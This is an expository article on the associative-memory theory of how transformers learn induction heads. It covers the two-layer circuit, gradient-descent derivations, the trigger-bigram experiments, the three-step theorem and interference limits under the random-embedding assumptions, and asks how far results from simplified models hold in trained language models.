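# Simplifying assumptions in the associative-memory account of induction heads, and whether its results transfer to trained language models

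## Induction heads and weight matrices that act as memories

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network used in modern language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, if a story mentions "Captain Okafor" once and later repeats "Captain", an induction head makes "Okafor" a likely next word, even if the two words never appeared side by side in the training data.

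Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found induction heads by analyzing very small transformers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then argued that these heads may be the main source of in-context learning in models of every size. In-context learning here means the fall in prediction error as a model has more preceding text to use. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, proposed an explanation of how training produces induction heads. In this memory account, the weight matrices involved are associative memories, which store pairs of vectors, and gradient descent learns these pairs one layer at a time. The account reaches exact results by greatly simplifying the transformer, and it is an open question how many of those results hold in models without these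 simplifications.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and, at each position, outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers. Many models add a positional embedding, a second vector that depends only on the position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to it. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, it can contain information about the token, its position, and whatever earlier layers have added.

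Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query $W_Q x$, a key $W_K x$ and a value $W_V x$ from each position's vector $x$. The score between the current position $t$ and an earlier position $s$ is the inner product of the query at $t$ with the key at $s$. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at $t$.

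The four matrices act only in two pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, the key-query matrix, determines which positions the head attends to, and the product $W_O W_V$, the value-output matrix, determines what it outputs when it attends to them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separate and can be studied separately, and the memory account depends on that separation throughout.

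After the attention heads, each layer has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which applies two matrices with a nonlinear function between them to each position separately. Layer normalization rescales a vector to a standard size, usually just before it enters a block. After the last layer, the unembedding computes a logit, or raw score, for each token in the vocabulary by taking the inner product of that token's output embedding and the final residual vector. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

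### The two-layer circuit

An induction head cannot do its work alone. It needs a partner in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, and the two together form the induction circuit. Take the sequence "Captain Okafor slept while Captain", with each word as one token. The previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and writes a tag there:

| Position | Token | Tag from the previous-token head |
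|---|---|---|
| 1 | Captain | none, as nothing precedes it |
| 2 | Okafor | "after Captain" |
| 3 | slept | "after Okafor" |
| 4 | while | "after slept" |
| 5 | Captain | "after while" |

The induction head, in the second layer, now predicts what follows position 5. Its query there comes from the token "Captain", and its keys come from the tags. Only the tag at position 2 matches the query, so nearly all the attention goes to that position. The head reads the token there, "Okafor", and adds a vector to the residual stream that points towards Okafor's output embedding, which raises the logit for "Okafor".

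The tag "after Captain" has to be a different vector from the embedding of "Captain". Otherwise, the query at position 5 would match positions 1 and 5, which both hold the plain embedding, and the head would copy "Captain". The value-output matrix of the previous-token head prevents this by turning the embedding into a new vector before writing it. Elhage and colleagues call shifting the keys by one token the central trick of the circuit.

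It also explains why an ordinary transformer with a single layer has no induction heads. In the first layer, the key at position 2 can depend only on "Okafor" and the number 2, so it contains no information about "Captain" coming before. The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined did copy earlier tokens, but only into places where the training statistics already made those tokens plausible. Two-layer models did not have this restriction. Their induction heads attended to the right places even on a string of random tokens repeated three times, where no stored statistic could help.

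### Storing pairs in a matrix

The outer product $v u^\top$ of two vectors is a matrix, and multiplying it by a vector $x$ gives $v\,(u^\top x)$: the vector $v$, scaled by how much $x$ overlaps with $u$. So the matrix $v u^\top$ stores a single association. Put $u$ in (at length one) and $v$ comes out; put in something at right angles to $u$ and nothing comes out. An associative memory is a sum of such terms,

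$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top ,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength with which the matrix links input $u_i$ to output $v_j$. The idea is much older than transformers. Bietti and colleagues compare their version to matrix memories that Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins described in 1969 and Kohonen in 1972.

To read the memory at $u_k$, multiply:

$$W u_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j \,(u_i^\top u_k).$$

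If the inputs are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and any two have inner product zero, every term of $W u_k$ with $i \neq k$ vanishes, leaving $\sum_j \alpha_{kj} v_j$, which is everything the matrix stores about $u_k$. If the outputs are orthonormal too, the score $v_j^\top W u_k$ equals $\alpha_{kj}$ exactly.

Three pairs are enough to see this, and to see it fail. Let the inputs be $u_1=(1,0,0)$, $u_2=(0,1,0)$ and $u_3=(0,0,1)$, and the outputs $v_1=(0,1,0)$, $v_2=(0,0,1)$ and $v_3=(1,0,0)$. Store each pair with strength one:

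$$W = v_1u_1^\top + v_2u_2^\top + v_3u_3^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1\\ 1&0&0\\ 0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by $u_1$ picks out the first column, $(0,1,0)$, which is $v_1$. The other two inputs work in the same way.

Now tilt the second input towards the first, to $u_2=(0.3,\,0.954,\,0)$. It still has length one, but its inner product with $u_1$ is 0.3 instead of 0. Build the matrix again from the new vectors and read it at $u_1$:

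$$W u_1 = 1\cdot v_1 + 0.3\cdot v_2 + 0\cdot v_3 = (0,\,1,\,0.3).$$

Some of $v_2$ has leaked into the answer, an error called interference. Here it does little harm, since $v_1$ still has the highest score, 1 against 0.3 and 0. After a softmax, the probability of the right answer drops from about 58% to 54%. But the harm depends on the strengths of the stored pairs. If the second pair had been stored with strength 4, the leak would have been $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$, and reading the memory at $u_1$ would have returned $v_2$ instead of $v_1$. Each additional pair can also add its own leak. Bietti and colleagues use independent random vectors as embeddings because such vectors are nearly orthogonal in many dimensions.

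Each step of the induction circuit is a lookup of this kind. In the previous-token head, the key-query matrix pairs each position with the one before it. In the induction head, the key-query matrix pairs each token's embedding with the tag for that token ("Captain" with "after Captain"), and the value-output matrix pairs each token's embedding with the same token's output embedding, so attending to a word makes the model more likely to produce it.

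The residual stream at position 2 holds the sum of the embedding of "Okafor", perhaps a positional embedding, and the tag. A matrix acts on each part of a sum separately, so the induction head's key-query matrix responds to the tag and returns close to nothing for the other parts, if they are nearly orthogonal to the vectors it stores. The circuit could hardly work without this separation, because every position holds a sum of vectors.

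### Why gradient descent writes such memories

That a matrix can store pairs does not mean that training will make it do so. Bietti and colleagues supply the link in a short lemma. They take one trainable matrix $W$ between two sets of fixed vectors: the input embeddings $w_E(z)$ and the output embeddings $w_U(k)$. The model sees a token $z$ and has to predict a token $y$. Its logit for candidate $k$ is

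$$\xi_k = w_U(k)^\top W\, w_E(z).$$

The gradient follows from the chain rule. For the cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to $\xi_k$ is $\hat p(k|z)$, the probability the model gives to $k$, minus one if $k$ is the correct answer and minus zero if not. The derivative of $\xi_k$ with respect to $W$ is the outer product $w_U(k)\,w_E(z)^\top$. Multiply the two, sum over candidates and average over the data:

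$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\hat p(k|z) - p(k|z))\; w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top\big],$$

where $p(k|z)$ is the true frequency of $k$ after $z$. The gradient is itself a sum of outer products of embeddings. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of it at every step, so after any number of steps $W$ consists of a scaled copy of its starting value plus a weighted sum of stored pairs. If the starting value is random and $d$ is large, it contributes almost nothing when one reads a stored pair.

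The coefficients determine how much each association changes. In a vocabulary of four tokens where "Angeles" always follows "Los", a model starting from $W=0$ gives every candidate a probability of 1/4. After "Los", the first step strengthens the link to "Angeles" in proportion to $1-\tfrac14=\tfrac34$ and weakens the link to each of the other three tokens in proportion to $\tfrac14$. Both changes also scale with how often "Los" occurs, so the model learns associations for common tokens sooner. The updates shrink as the predictions improve and stop when $\hat p$ matches $p$. The loss in this setting is convex, so it has no suboptimal local minima, and gradient descent with a suitable step size gets close to the best possible $W$.

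"Los Angeles" is a global bigram, a next-token statistic that holds across all texts, so the weights can store it. No fixed matrix can store "Captain Okafor" in advance, because that bigram holds in only one story. The induction circuit instead stores pairs that are useful in every story, such as "Captain" with "after Captain", and takes the particular name from the context.

However, the lemma covers only one matrix, with a single token as input and fixed embeddings. In ordinary training the embeddings also change, so a pair stored early may link two vectors that the model no longer uses. Inputs inside a transformer are also sums of many vectors, but this gap is easier to close. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) computes one gradient step on the output matrix of a second attention layer, whose input is an average over the whole sequence, and again obtains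 a sum of outer products. Each term pairs a token's output embedding with the average input for sequences where that token is the answer.

### What it would mean for a result to transfer

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) defend the use of simplified neural networks, including associative-memory models, because a setting simple enough for exact calculation reveals mechanisms to look for in realistic networks. Physicists similarly use the hydrogen atom, which they can solve exactly, as a guide to atoms they cannot. Simon, Kunin and colleagues also want a theory to state explicitly where it stops applying.

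In their study of induction heads, Bietti and colleagues use one head per layer and freeze most matrices. This lets them assign a single function to each matrix they still train and check whether the matrix performs it. With more heads and layers, the same association may be stored in different places in different training runs.

These simplifying assumptions create what *Position* (2026), an essay on how machine learning research should work, describes as a transfer gap between the stylized models of theory and the systems people use. The essay recommends treating theory as partial and probing trained models directly. Research on grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and only much later generalizes, gives reason for caution. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues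 (2026) conclude that nobody has yet shown the quantitative findings on grokking to carry over to the training of large language models. Induction heads at least offer a fair test of transfer, since according to *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) they were the first family of mechanisms that researchers found in both toy and large models.

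"Transfer" can mean three things here. The most demanding is that a trained language model uses the same mechanism, so that multiplying its matrices by the right vectors recovers the predicted pairs. This is hard to establish. Olsson and colleagues found that many layers and MLP blocks made the exact circuitry of large models much harder to identify. They rated their evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large ones.

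A theory of training also predicts an order of events, which researchers can check using saved copies of a model, without decoding its weights. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) takes this approach with three models of about a billion parameters each. It tracks induction heads, previous-token heads and the attention sink, which is the tendency of heads to attend to the first token, through training. In the models trained on the DCLM corpus, the induction heads and the sink formed separately, one appearing after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens as the other. Matching the predicted order is weaker evidence for a theory than matching the mechanism, because different circuits could form in the same order.

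The least demanding sense is that the large model shares only the small model's behaviour of continuing repeated patterns. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads in large models this way, by what they do on repeated random tokens. But more than one mechanism can produce this behaviour. Elhage and colleagues note that models with positional embeddings in the residual stream can also use a second algorithm, based on arithmetic on positions instead of tags. Barez and colleagues recount that Olsson's team altered the attention computation so that each key already included information from the previous token. One-layer models then acquired an in-context ability that they otherwise never develop, without a previous-token head. A language model could therefore repeat a random string correctly without the stored pairs that the memory account predicts.

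## The simplified model and what was concluded from it

To find out which pairs a transformer stores during training, Bietti and colleagues designed a task in which fixed statistics determine some next tokens and the current sequence alone determines the rest. They simplified the transformer so that each trainable matrix had one function, wrote out by hand the memory each should hold, and checked whether gradient descent produced those memories.

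### The trigger-bigram task

The tokens are the 65 characters that appear in a small file of Shakespeare's plays, and every sequence is 256 characters long. Most characters depend only on the one before, with the same probabilities as in the plays. The exceptions come after $K$ special characters, the trigger tokens. Each sequence pairs every trigger with a randomly chosen output token, which then follows that trigger every time it occurs in the sequence. If $\pi_b(j|i)$ is the probability that $j$ follows $i$ in Shakespeare, and trigger $q_k$ has output $o_k$, then within one sequence

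$$p(j|i)=\begin{cases}\pi_b(j|i) & \text{if } i \text{ is not a trigger,}\\ 1 & \text{if } i=q_k \text{ and } j=o_k,\\ 0 & \text{if } i=q_k \text{ and } j\neq o_k.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the triggers are "h" and "o", and the draw pairs "h" with "v" and "o" with "s". The sequence might then begin "thveros thv". The pair "ve" is a global bigram from Shakespeare's text. The first "v" can't be predicted, but the second can, because "v" followed "h" earlier in the sequence. In the next sequence, "h" may be paired with "m" instead.

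The task has two versions. With fixed triggers, the same $K$ characters act as triggers in every sequence. With random triggers, the triggers are chosen anew for each sequence, so the model must be able to copy after any character. In most of the experiments, outputs are sampled uniformly from all 65 characters.

Bietti and colleagues first trained an ordinary two-layer transformer, with MLPs and one attention head per layer, on this task. They measured accuracy only on output tokens, starting from each trigger's second occurrence, since the first output is drawn at random. The model reached over 99% with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones. Part of that difference may come from the task itself, because when triggers are random, a single occurrence of "hv" does not establish that "h" is a trigger. A one-layer transformer reached only about 55%, still far above the 1.5% expected from random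 guessing. This is probably because an output token occurs at least as often as its trigger, so a model can narrow down the candidates just by counting characters.

### What is frozen and what is trained

The simplified model keeps the two layers and the single head in each. If $z_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p_t$ is the positional embedding, the model computes

$$x_t = w_E(z_t)+p_t,$$

$$x'_t = x_t + W_O^1W_V^1\sum_{s\le t} a_{ts}\,x_s,\qquad a_{ts}\propto \exp\!\big(x_t^\top W_K^1 x_s\big),$$

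$$x''_t = x'_t + W_O^2W_V^2\sum_{s\le t} b_{ts}\,x'_s,\qquad b_{ts}\propto \exp\!\big(x_t'^{\top} W_K^2 x'_s\big).$$

The superscripts 1 and 2 on the matrices give the layer. A last matrix $W_F$ acts on $x''_t$ and adds its result to it, and the inner product of this sum with $w_U(k)$ is the logit for token $k$. Only four matrices train:

| Part of the model | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings $w_E$, output embeddings $w_U$, positional embeddings $p_t$ | Random and frozen |
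| Query matrices of both layers | Fixed to the identity, so $W_K$ alone is the key-query matrix |
| $W_V^1$, $W_O^1$ and $W_V^2$ | Random and frozen |
| $W_K^1$, $W_K^2$ and $W_O^2$ | Trained |
| $W_F$, a linear matrix in place of an MLP | Trained, or left out in some runs |
| Layer normalization | Left out |

Bietti and colleagues also ran a version with every parameter trained and one with four heads.

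### The four constructed memories

With $N=65$ characters, $T=256$ positions and $Q$ the set of characters that can be triggers, the following matrices solve the task:

$$W_K^1=\sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\,p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^2=\sum_{k\in Q} w_E(k)\,\big(W_O^1W_V^1w_E(k)\big)^\top,$$

$$W_O^2=\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k)\,\big(W_V^2w_E(k)\big)^\top, \qquad W_F=\sum_{i,j}\log \pi_b(j|i)\; w_U(j)\,w_E(i)^\top .$$

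The matrix $W_K^1$ produces the previous-token head. Multiplying it by $p_{t-1}$ returns $p_t$, which matches the query at position $t$, so each position attends to the one before it. The matrix stores 255 such pairs $(p_{t-1}, p_t)$.

The head then has to write a tag such as "after h", and the frozen product $W_O^1W_V^1$ does this without training. Because the product is a random matrix, it maps the embedding of "h" to a vector that is nearly orthogonal to all the plain embeddings. Any such vector can serve as the tag, as long as the next layer learns to recognize it.

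The memory $W_K^2$ turns each tag back into the plain embedding of its character, so when the current character is "h", its query matches the position tagged "after h". With fixed triggers, it needs only $K$ pairs, but with random triggers it needs a pair for every character that can be a trigger.

Attention is now on the position that holds "v". The frozen matrix $W_V^2$ scrambles the embedding of "v", and $W_O^2$ links the scrambled vector to the output embedding of "v". $W_O^2$ needs 65 of these linked pairs, one for each character.

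The fourth memory, $W_F$, stores the global bigrams and is not part of the induction circuit. It holds $65^2=4225$ strengths, each the logarithm of a probability, so that the final softmax reproduces the Shakespeare frequencies. A bigram that never occurs would need a strength of minus infinity, so *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* replaces the zero probability with a small positive number.

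The attention memories are much too weak as written. With strength one, the previous position gets a score of 1 and every other position gets 0. At position 256, the softmax gives the previous position a weight of $e/(e+255)$, about 1%. A strength of 10 raises this to about 99%. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* finds a similar problem with $W_O^2$. If a token has a global probability of 0.1, $W_F$ contributes $\log 0.1\approx-2.3$ to its logit, which can outweigh the evidence from the context unless $W_O^2$ is stronger. The construction therefore specifies which vectors to pair, but training must also find suitable strengths.

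### Six conclusions from the training runs

Bietti and colleagues trained the model by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, on 512 new sequences at each step. In one group of runs, they removed $W_F$ and counted the loss only on output tokens from the second occurrence of each trigger, to study the induction circuit alone. In the others, they trained $W_F$ as well and counted the loss on all tokens. They drew six conclusions from these runs.

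(1) The trained matrices match the constructed memories. The evidence is the memory recall score, the share of intended pairs for which a matrix ranks the right partner first. For a set $M$ of pairs $(i,j)$ with inputs $u_i$ and outputs $v_j$, it is

$$R(W)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\mathbf 1\Big[\arg\max_{j'}\; v_{j'}^\top W u_i=j\Big].$$

A random matrix in place of $W_O^2$ would score about 1/65. When all three attention matrices were trained together, the scores rose close to one and accuracy on the output tokens became nearly perfect, although $W_K^1$ lagged at late positions.

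However, the score depends only on rankings. A matrix could score one even if its pairs were too weak to direct any attention, or if it contained much besides the intended pairs. The near-perfect accuracy rules out the first possibility but not the second. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, give an example of the second. They study a one-layer model on a similar task, with information about the previous token built into the input. They set the value matrix and the unembedding to ideal values and run gradient descent on the key-query matrix alone until its direction converges. In one instance, with one trigger and two possible outputs, the cosine between the result and the constructed memory is $2/\sqrt{12}\approx0.58$. The intended pair therefore accounts for a third of the matrix's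 squared norm, and other terms account for the rest. Conclusion (1) is thus much better supported as a claim about which partner ranks first than as a claim that the matrices contain nothing else.

(2) The model learns global bigrams before the induction circuit. When all four matrices trained together, the loss on ordinary characters fell within the first iterations, and the predictions of $W_F$ quickly approached the Shakespeare frequencies. Accuracy on the output tokens rose later. This order is to be expected, because a global bigram takes one lookup in one matrix, starting from a token already in the residual stream. The induction circuit takes three lookups, and getting one right helps little while the others are wrong. The recall score of $W_O^2$ also rose early, but predictions of the output tokens barely improved because attention was still spread over the whole sequence.

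*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) reports the same order of learning in a variant of the task. The variant adds a "noise" token that follows the trigger half the time in every sequence, much as "the" often follows "to" in English. A two-layer model with nonlinear MLPs first learned to predict the noise token after the trigger, and then, more slowly, learned to predict the output token from the context. With the second layer's MLP removed after training, the model gave the right output token a probability of about 0.98, so the noise association was stored mainly in that MLP. This makes conclusion (2) less dependent on the choice of feed-forward layer, but the data are still Shakespeare bigrams with a trigger added.

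(3) The model learns the output matrix $W_O^2$ first, then the second-layer key-query matrix $W_K^2$, then the first-layer one, $W_K^1$. Bietti and colleagues tested this by keeping some of the matrices frozen until iteration 300. Trained alone, $W_O^2$ learned the right pairs even though attention was close to uniform. The key-query matrices learned nothing until $W_O^2$ had been trained. $W_K^2$ then learned more easily with $W_K^1$ frozen than $W_K^1$ did with $W_K^2$ frozen, though training both together worked better still. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, later proved that the same order arises without freezing. Their model has to recall the label of an item from a list of $n$ item-label pairs, and they reduce it to three trainable numbers, one for the strength of each step of the circuit. All three start at zero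 and train at the same time. The output strength emerges in a time proportional to $n$, and the other two in times proportional to $n^2$, with the second layer ahead of the first. The proof needs orthonormal inputs and holds only for these three numbers, but it shows that the order is not just a side effect of training the matrices in turn.

(4) Few, rare or random triggers slow learning, and uniform outputs generalize better. With fewer triggers in a sequence, or with fixed triggers that rarely occur, the data contain fewer output tokens, and the recall scores suggested that this slowed $W_O^2$. Random triggers seemed to slow the key-query matrices instead, since $W_K^2$ then has to store many more pairs and each pair appears less often. Bietti and colleagues also compared outputs drawn uniformly with outputs drawn from the Shakespeare bigrams, where the trigger "h" would usually get a letter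 that often follows it anyway. Models trained on the bigram outputs lost accuracy on uniform ones, while models trained on uniform outputs did well on both, with little extra training. On the memory account, this is because $W_O^2$ needs a pair for every character it may have to copy, and it has few chances to learn the pair for a character that seldom appears as an output.

(5) The model stores early positions faster than late ones. The recall score of $W_K^1$ rose much sooner for pairs near the start of the sequence, probably because triggers tend to first appear there, and the previous-token head is needed at those first appearances.

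(6) $W_O^2$ and $W_F$ come to compete late in training. In the runs with all four matrices, the scores for both memories got slightly worse after the circuit had formed. Bietti and colleagues suggest that this happens because the input to $W_F$ changes. Early in training, the input contains little except the current token, its position and some diffuse averages. Once the induction head works, it also contains a clear vector for the retrieved token, which $W_F$ can use to improve its predictions. Both matrices can then contribute to predicting an output token, so neither is limited to its role in the construction. The effect was small in these runs, but this is the only one of the six findings in which the division of labour weakens with further training.

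### The three-step theorem

Bietti and colleagues also give a theorem, which they state informally, on why training finds these memories. One gradient step on each of $W_O^2$, $W_K^2$ and $W_K^1$, in that order, is enough to write the induction circuit. The theorem takes over the frozen matrices of the simplified model and assumes that $d$ is large enough for interference not to matter, without a precise bound on how large. It also needs several premises that the experiments do not share:

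| | Training experiments | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers per sequence | $K$ | One |
| Distribution of the tokens | Shakespeare bigrams, apart from the outputs | Uniform |
| Where the loss counts | All tokens, or all outputs from a trigger's second occurrence | Only the output after the second trigger, which ends the input |
| Data | 512 new sequences per step | Infinite, so each step follows the population gradient |
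| Updates | Many steps, usually on several matrices at once | One step per matrix, in a set order |
| Attention | Softmax | Linear approximation to the softmax |
| Inputs to keys, queries and values | The same residual vector | Separate vectors |
| $W_F$ | Present in some runs | Absent |

In a single sequence, the trigger $q$ first occurs at position $m$, its output $y$ follows at $m+1$, and $q$ occurs again at the last position, $T$. The model has to predict $y$.

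In the first step, the three trainable matrices are at zero. Attention is uniform, so the second layer simply averages over the sequence, and every candidate has a predicted probability of $1/N$. By the gradient formula for a single memory, a step of size $\eta$ gives the link from token $j$ to output $k$ a strength of

$$\eta\;\mathbb E\Big[\big(\mathbf 1[y=k]-\tfrac1N\big)\,c_j\Big]=\frac{\eta}{N}\Big(\mathbb E[c_j\,|\,y=k]-\mathbb E[c_j]\Big),$$

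where $c_j$ is the fraction of positions that hold $j$. If the answer is $k$, then position $m+1$ certainly holds $k$, where it would otherwise have done so with a probability of $1/N$. The bracket is therefore about $\frac1T(1-\frac1N)$ for $j=k$ and about $-\frac{1}{TN}$ for any other $j$. With 65 characters, the right link is positive and 64 times as large as each of the wrong ones, which are negative. After one step $W_O^2$ thus ranks every pair correctly, although the model still predicts badly, because it averages the one useful position with all the others.

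In the second step, $W_K^2$ changes to put more attention on positions that hold $y$, above all $m+1$. This lowers the loss because $W_O^2$ can now turn a copy of $y$ into a prediction of $y$. The step therefore pairs the query, the embedding of $q$, with the key at $m+1$. The previous-token head does not exist yet, so that key is an average of the tags of all tokens up to $m+1$, and the tag of $q$ makes up only $1/(m+1)$ of it. But the other tokens differ from sequence to sequence, so their contributions even out, while the tag of $q$ is always present. Keys at later positions also contain this tag, but with less weight because they average over more tokens. Averaging over the data therefore leaves the intended pair in $W_K^2$, the embedding of $q$ with the tag of $q$.

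In the third step, the model can lower the loss by attending from $m+1$ to $m$ in the first layer, which makes the tag of $q$ stand out more at $m+1$. The gradient on $W_K^1$ therefore pairs $p_{m+1}$ with $p_m$. Since $m$ varies between sequences, the step adds a pair to $W_K^1$ for every position where a trigger can first occur, with strengths that fall towards the end of the sequence, in line with conclusion (5).

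Some premises matter more than others, and the first step depends heavily on the premise that tokens are uniformly distributed. In English text, "u" nearly always follows "q". If the answer in some sequence is "q", that sequence will contain an extra "u" as well as an extra "q", and the first step will link "u" to the output "q" almost as strongly as it links "q" to itself. $W_O^2$ still learned the right pairs in the experiments, which used Shakespeare bigrams, but it was trained for many steps, and these can correct a false link that a single step cannot.

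Counting the loss only after the second trigger has a similar effect. It removes every position where the best prediction is an ordinary bigram, which removes most of what $W_F$ would learn. So the theorem supports conclusions (1), (3) and (5) but has no bearing on (2) and (6), which are about $W_F$.

The linear approximation to the softmax is used mainly at the third step. By then $W_K^2$ is no longer zero and the second layer's attention is no longer uniform, which makes the exact gradient much harder to write down. The approximation is accurate for scores near zero, but the finished circuit needs scores of about 10 to pick out one position among 256. The theorem therefore explains how the right pairs are stored much better than it explains how attention becomes sharp.

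Fixing the training order in advance is common. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that most earlier theoretical work trains one component at a time with the others frozen. A theorem of this form cannot establish conclusion (3), because it assumes the order it would have to derive. It does show that this order works because each step relies on what the previous step has written. While $W_O^2$ is zero, the prediction does not depend on which position the model attends to, so the gradient on both key-query matrices is exactly zero.

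A later theorem replaces two of the other premises, infinite data and separate inputs. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, study a one-layer model that takes one gradient step on its value matrix and then one on its key-query matrix. They prove their result both for infinite data and for a finite number of sequences. The number of sequences that guarantees success is very large, growing with the fifth power of the vocabulary size for the value matrix, and the experiments of Bietti and colleagues succeeded with far fewer. The rigour also depends on simplifying the model. Its embeddings are exactly orthogonal, and it has no previous-token head to learn because its input at each position already includes the identity of the preceding token.

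Each input vector in this model combines a position, a token and the preceding token, and the key-query matrix receives all three. In the simplest case, where the two triggers are always the same distance apart, a single gradient step writes two useful memories into the matrix. One pairs the trigger with the tag "after the trigger", as in the memory account. The other pairs the last position with the position of the answer, a shortcut that ignores the tokens. Both work on the training data, but the shortcut fails when the spacing changes.

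Which of them wins depends on how varied the training sequences are. Kawata and colleagues give each sequence $\ell$ irrelevant tokens before the first trigger and another $\ell$ between the triggers, where $\ell$ has probability $q_\ell$, and define the ratio

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

$R$ is 1 if $\ell$ always has the same value, and about 0.14 if $\ell$ is spread evenly over the values from 10 to 19. The trained model copies correctly at any spacing when $R$ is below one threshold, and fails on some sequences when $R$ is above a second threshold. Both thresholds are on the order of one over the number of possible triggers. Varying the spacing weakens the shortcut, which needs a separate pair for each spacing. The induction head needs a separate pair for each trigger, so it weakens as the number of possible triggers grows. This agrees with the slower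 learning that Bietti and colleagues saw with random triggers. The shortcut is of little use in their task because the triggers fall at irregular positions.

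## Frozen, random, near-orthogonal token embeddings

The simplified model assumes that token embeddings are frozen, random, and nearly orthogonal. Each assumption serves a different purpose in the associative-memory account, and any one can fail while the other two hold.

| Assumption | What it contributes | A case where only this one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Every gradient step adds links between the same vectors, so the steps add up to one memory | Vectors that start random and then train with the rest of the model |
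| Random | Overlaps are accidental, so the leaks from different pairs have random signs and mostly cancel | Fixed vectors that all share a small common component |
| Near-orthogonal | Reading a memory returns little except the stored partner | Fixed random vectors in only a few dimensions |

Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings to avoid explaining how a network learns its representations, and they say a fuller theory needs learned embeddings. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025) give a different reason in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, which is that the whole network uses each embedding, so training cannot tune it for one memory's small task. This justifies taking the embeddings as given when studying one matrix, but not assuming they are random.

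Some theorems, including those in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* and *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, go further and assume exact orthogonality. This removes interference but requires at least one dimension per token. Language models often have vocabularies of over 100,000 tokens and only a few thousand dimensions, so their embeddings cannot all be orthogonal.

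### How much interference a memory can bear

Bietti and colleagues leave a precise analysis of interference to later research, but the basic calculation is short. Suppose a matrix stores $M$ pairs with strength one, $W=\sum_i v_iu_i^\top$, and all the vectors are independent, random and of length one. The inner product of any two is then zero on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. Reading the memory at $u_k$ gives a wrong output $v_j$ the score

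$$v_j^\top W u_k = v_j^\top v_k + u_j^\top u_k + \sum_{i\neq j,k}(v_j^\top v_i)(u_i^\top u_k).$$

The first term is the overlap between the wrong output and the right one, and the second is the overlap between their inputs. Each has a variance of $1/d$. The sum contains $M-2$ products of two small overlaps, each with a variance of $1/d^2$. The standard deviation of a wrong score is therefore about

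$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{d}+\frac{M}{d^2}}.$$

The right score is 1, plus an error with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt M/d$.

| | Simplified model | Size of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions $d$ | 128 | 4,096 |
| Stored pairs $M$ | 65 | 128,000 |
| $2/d$ | 0.0156 | 0.0005 |
| $M/d^2$ | 0.0040 | 0.0076 |
| Standard deviation of a wrong score | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Typical highest wrong score in one reading | 0.33 | 0.40 |

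Both memories almost always rank the right partner first. The larger one stores about 2,000 times as many pairs in 32 times as many dimensions, and its individual errors are smaller. A confident prediction also requires large strengths. With 128,000 candidates and no interference, the right token gets a probability of 99% at a strength of 16.4. Interference raises the required strength modestly, to about 18 for a typical reading.

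The highest of $M$ wrong scores grows roughly as the standard deviation times $\sqrt{2\ln M}$, so a memory stays reliable while $M\ln M$ is well below $d^2$. Nichani and colleagues likewise prove that a $d\times d$ matrix can store a number of pairs proportional to $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors, if the embeddings are random and no two inputs share an output. With one-hot embeddings, which have a single 1 and are otherwise zero, it can store only $d$. They also trained matrices to map every token to itself, and the largest vocabulary that a matrix could handle with 99% accuracy grew as predicted. Although overlap between embeddings is harmful, it also lets a matrix store more pairs than it has dimensions.

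The condition that no two inputs share an output suits induction heads, because copying pairs each token with itself, but not global bigrams, because many words can precede "the". If $n$ inputs share an output, that output's score at an unrelated input is a sum of $n$ overlaps, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/d}$. This standard deviation is as large as the correct score once $n$ reaches $d$, and Nichani and colleagues note that capacity can then fall to about $d$ pairs.

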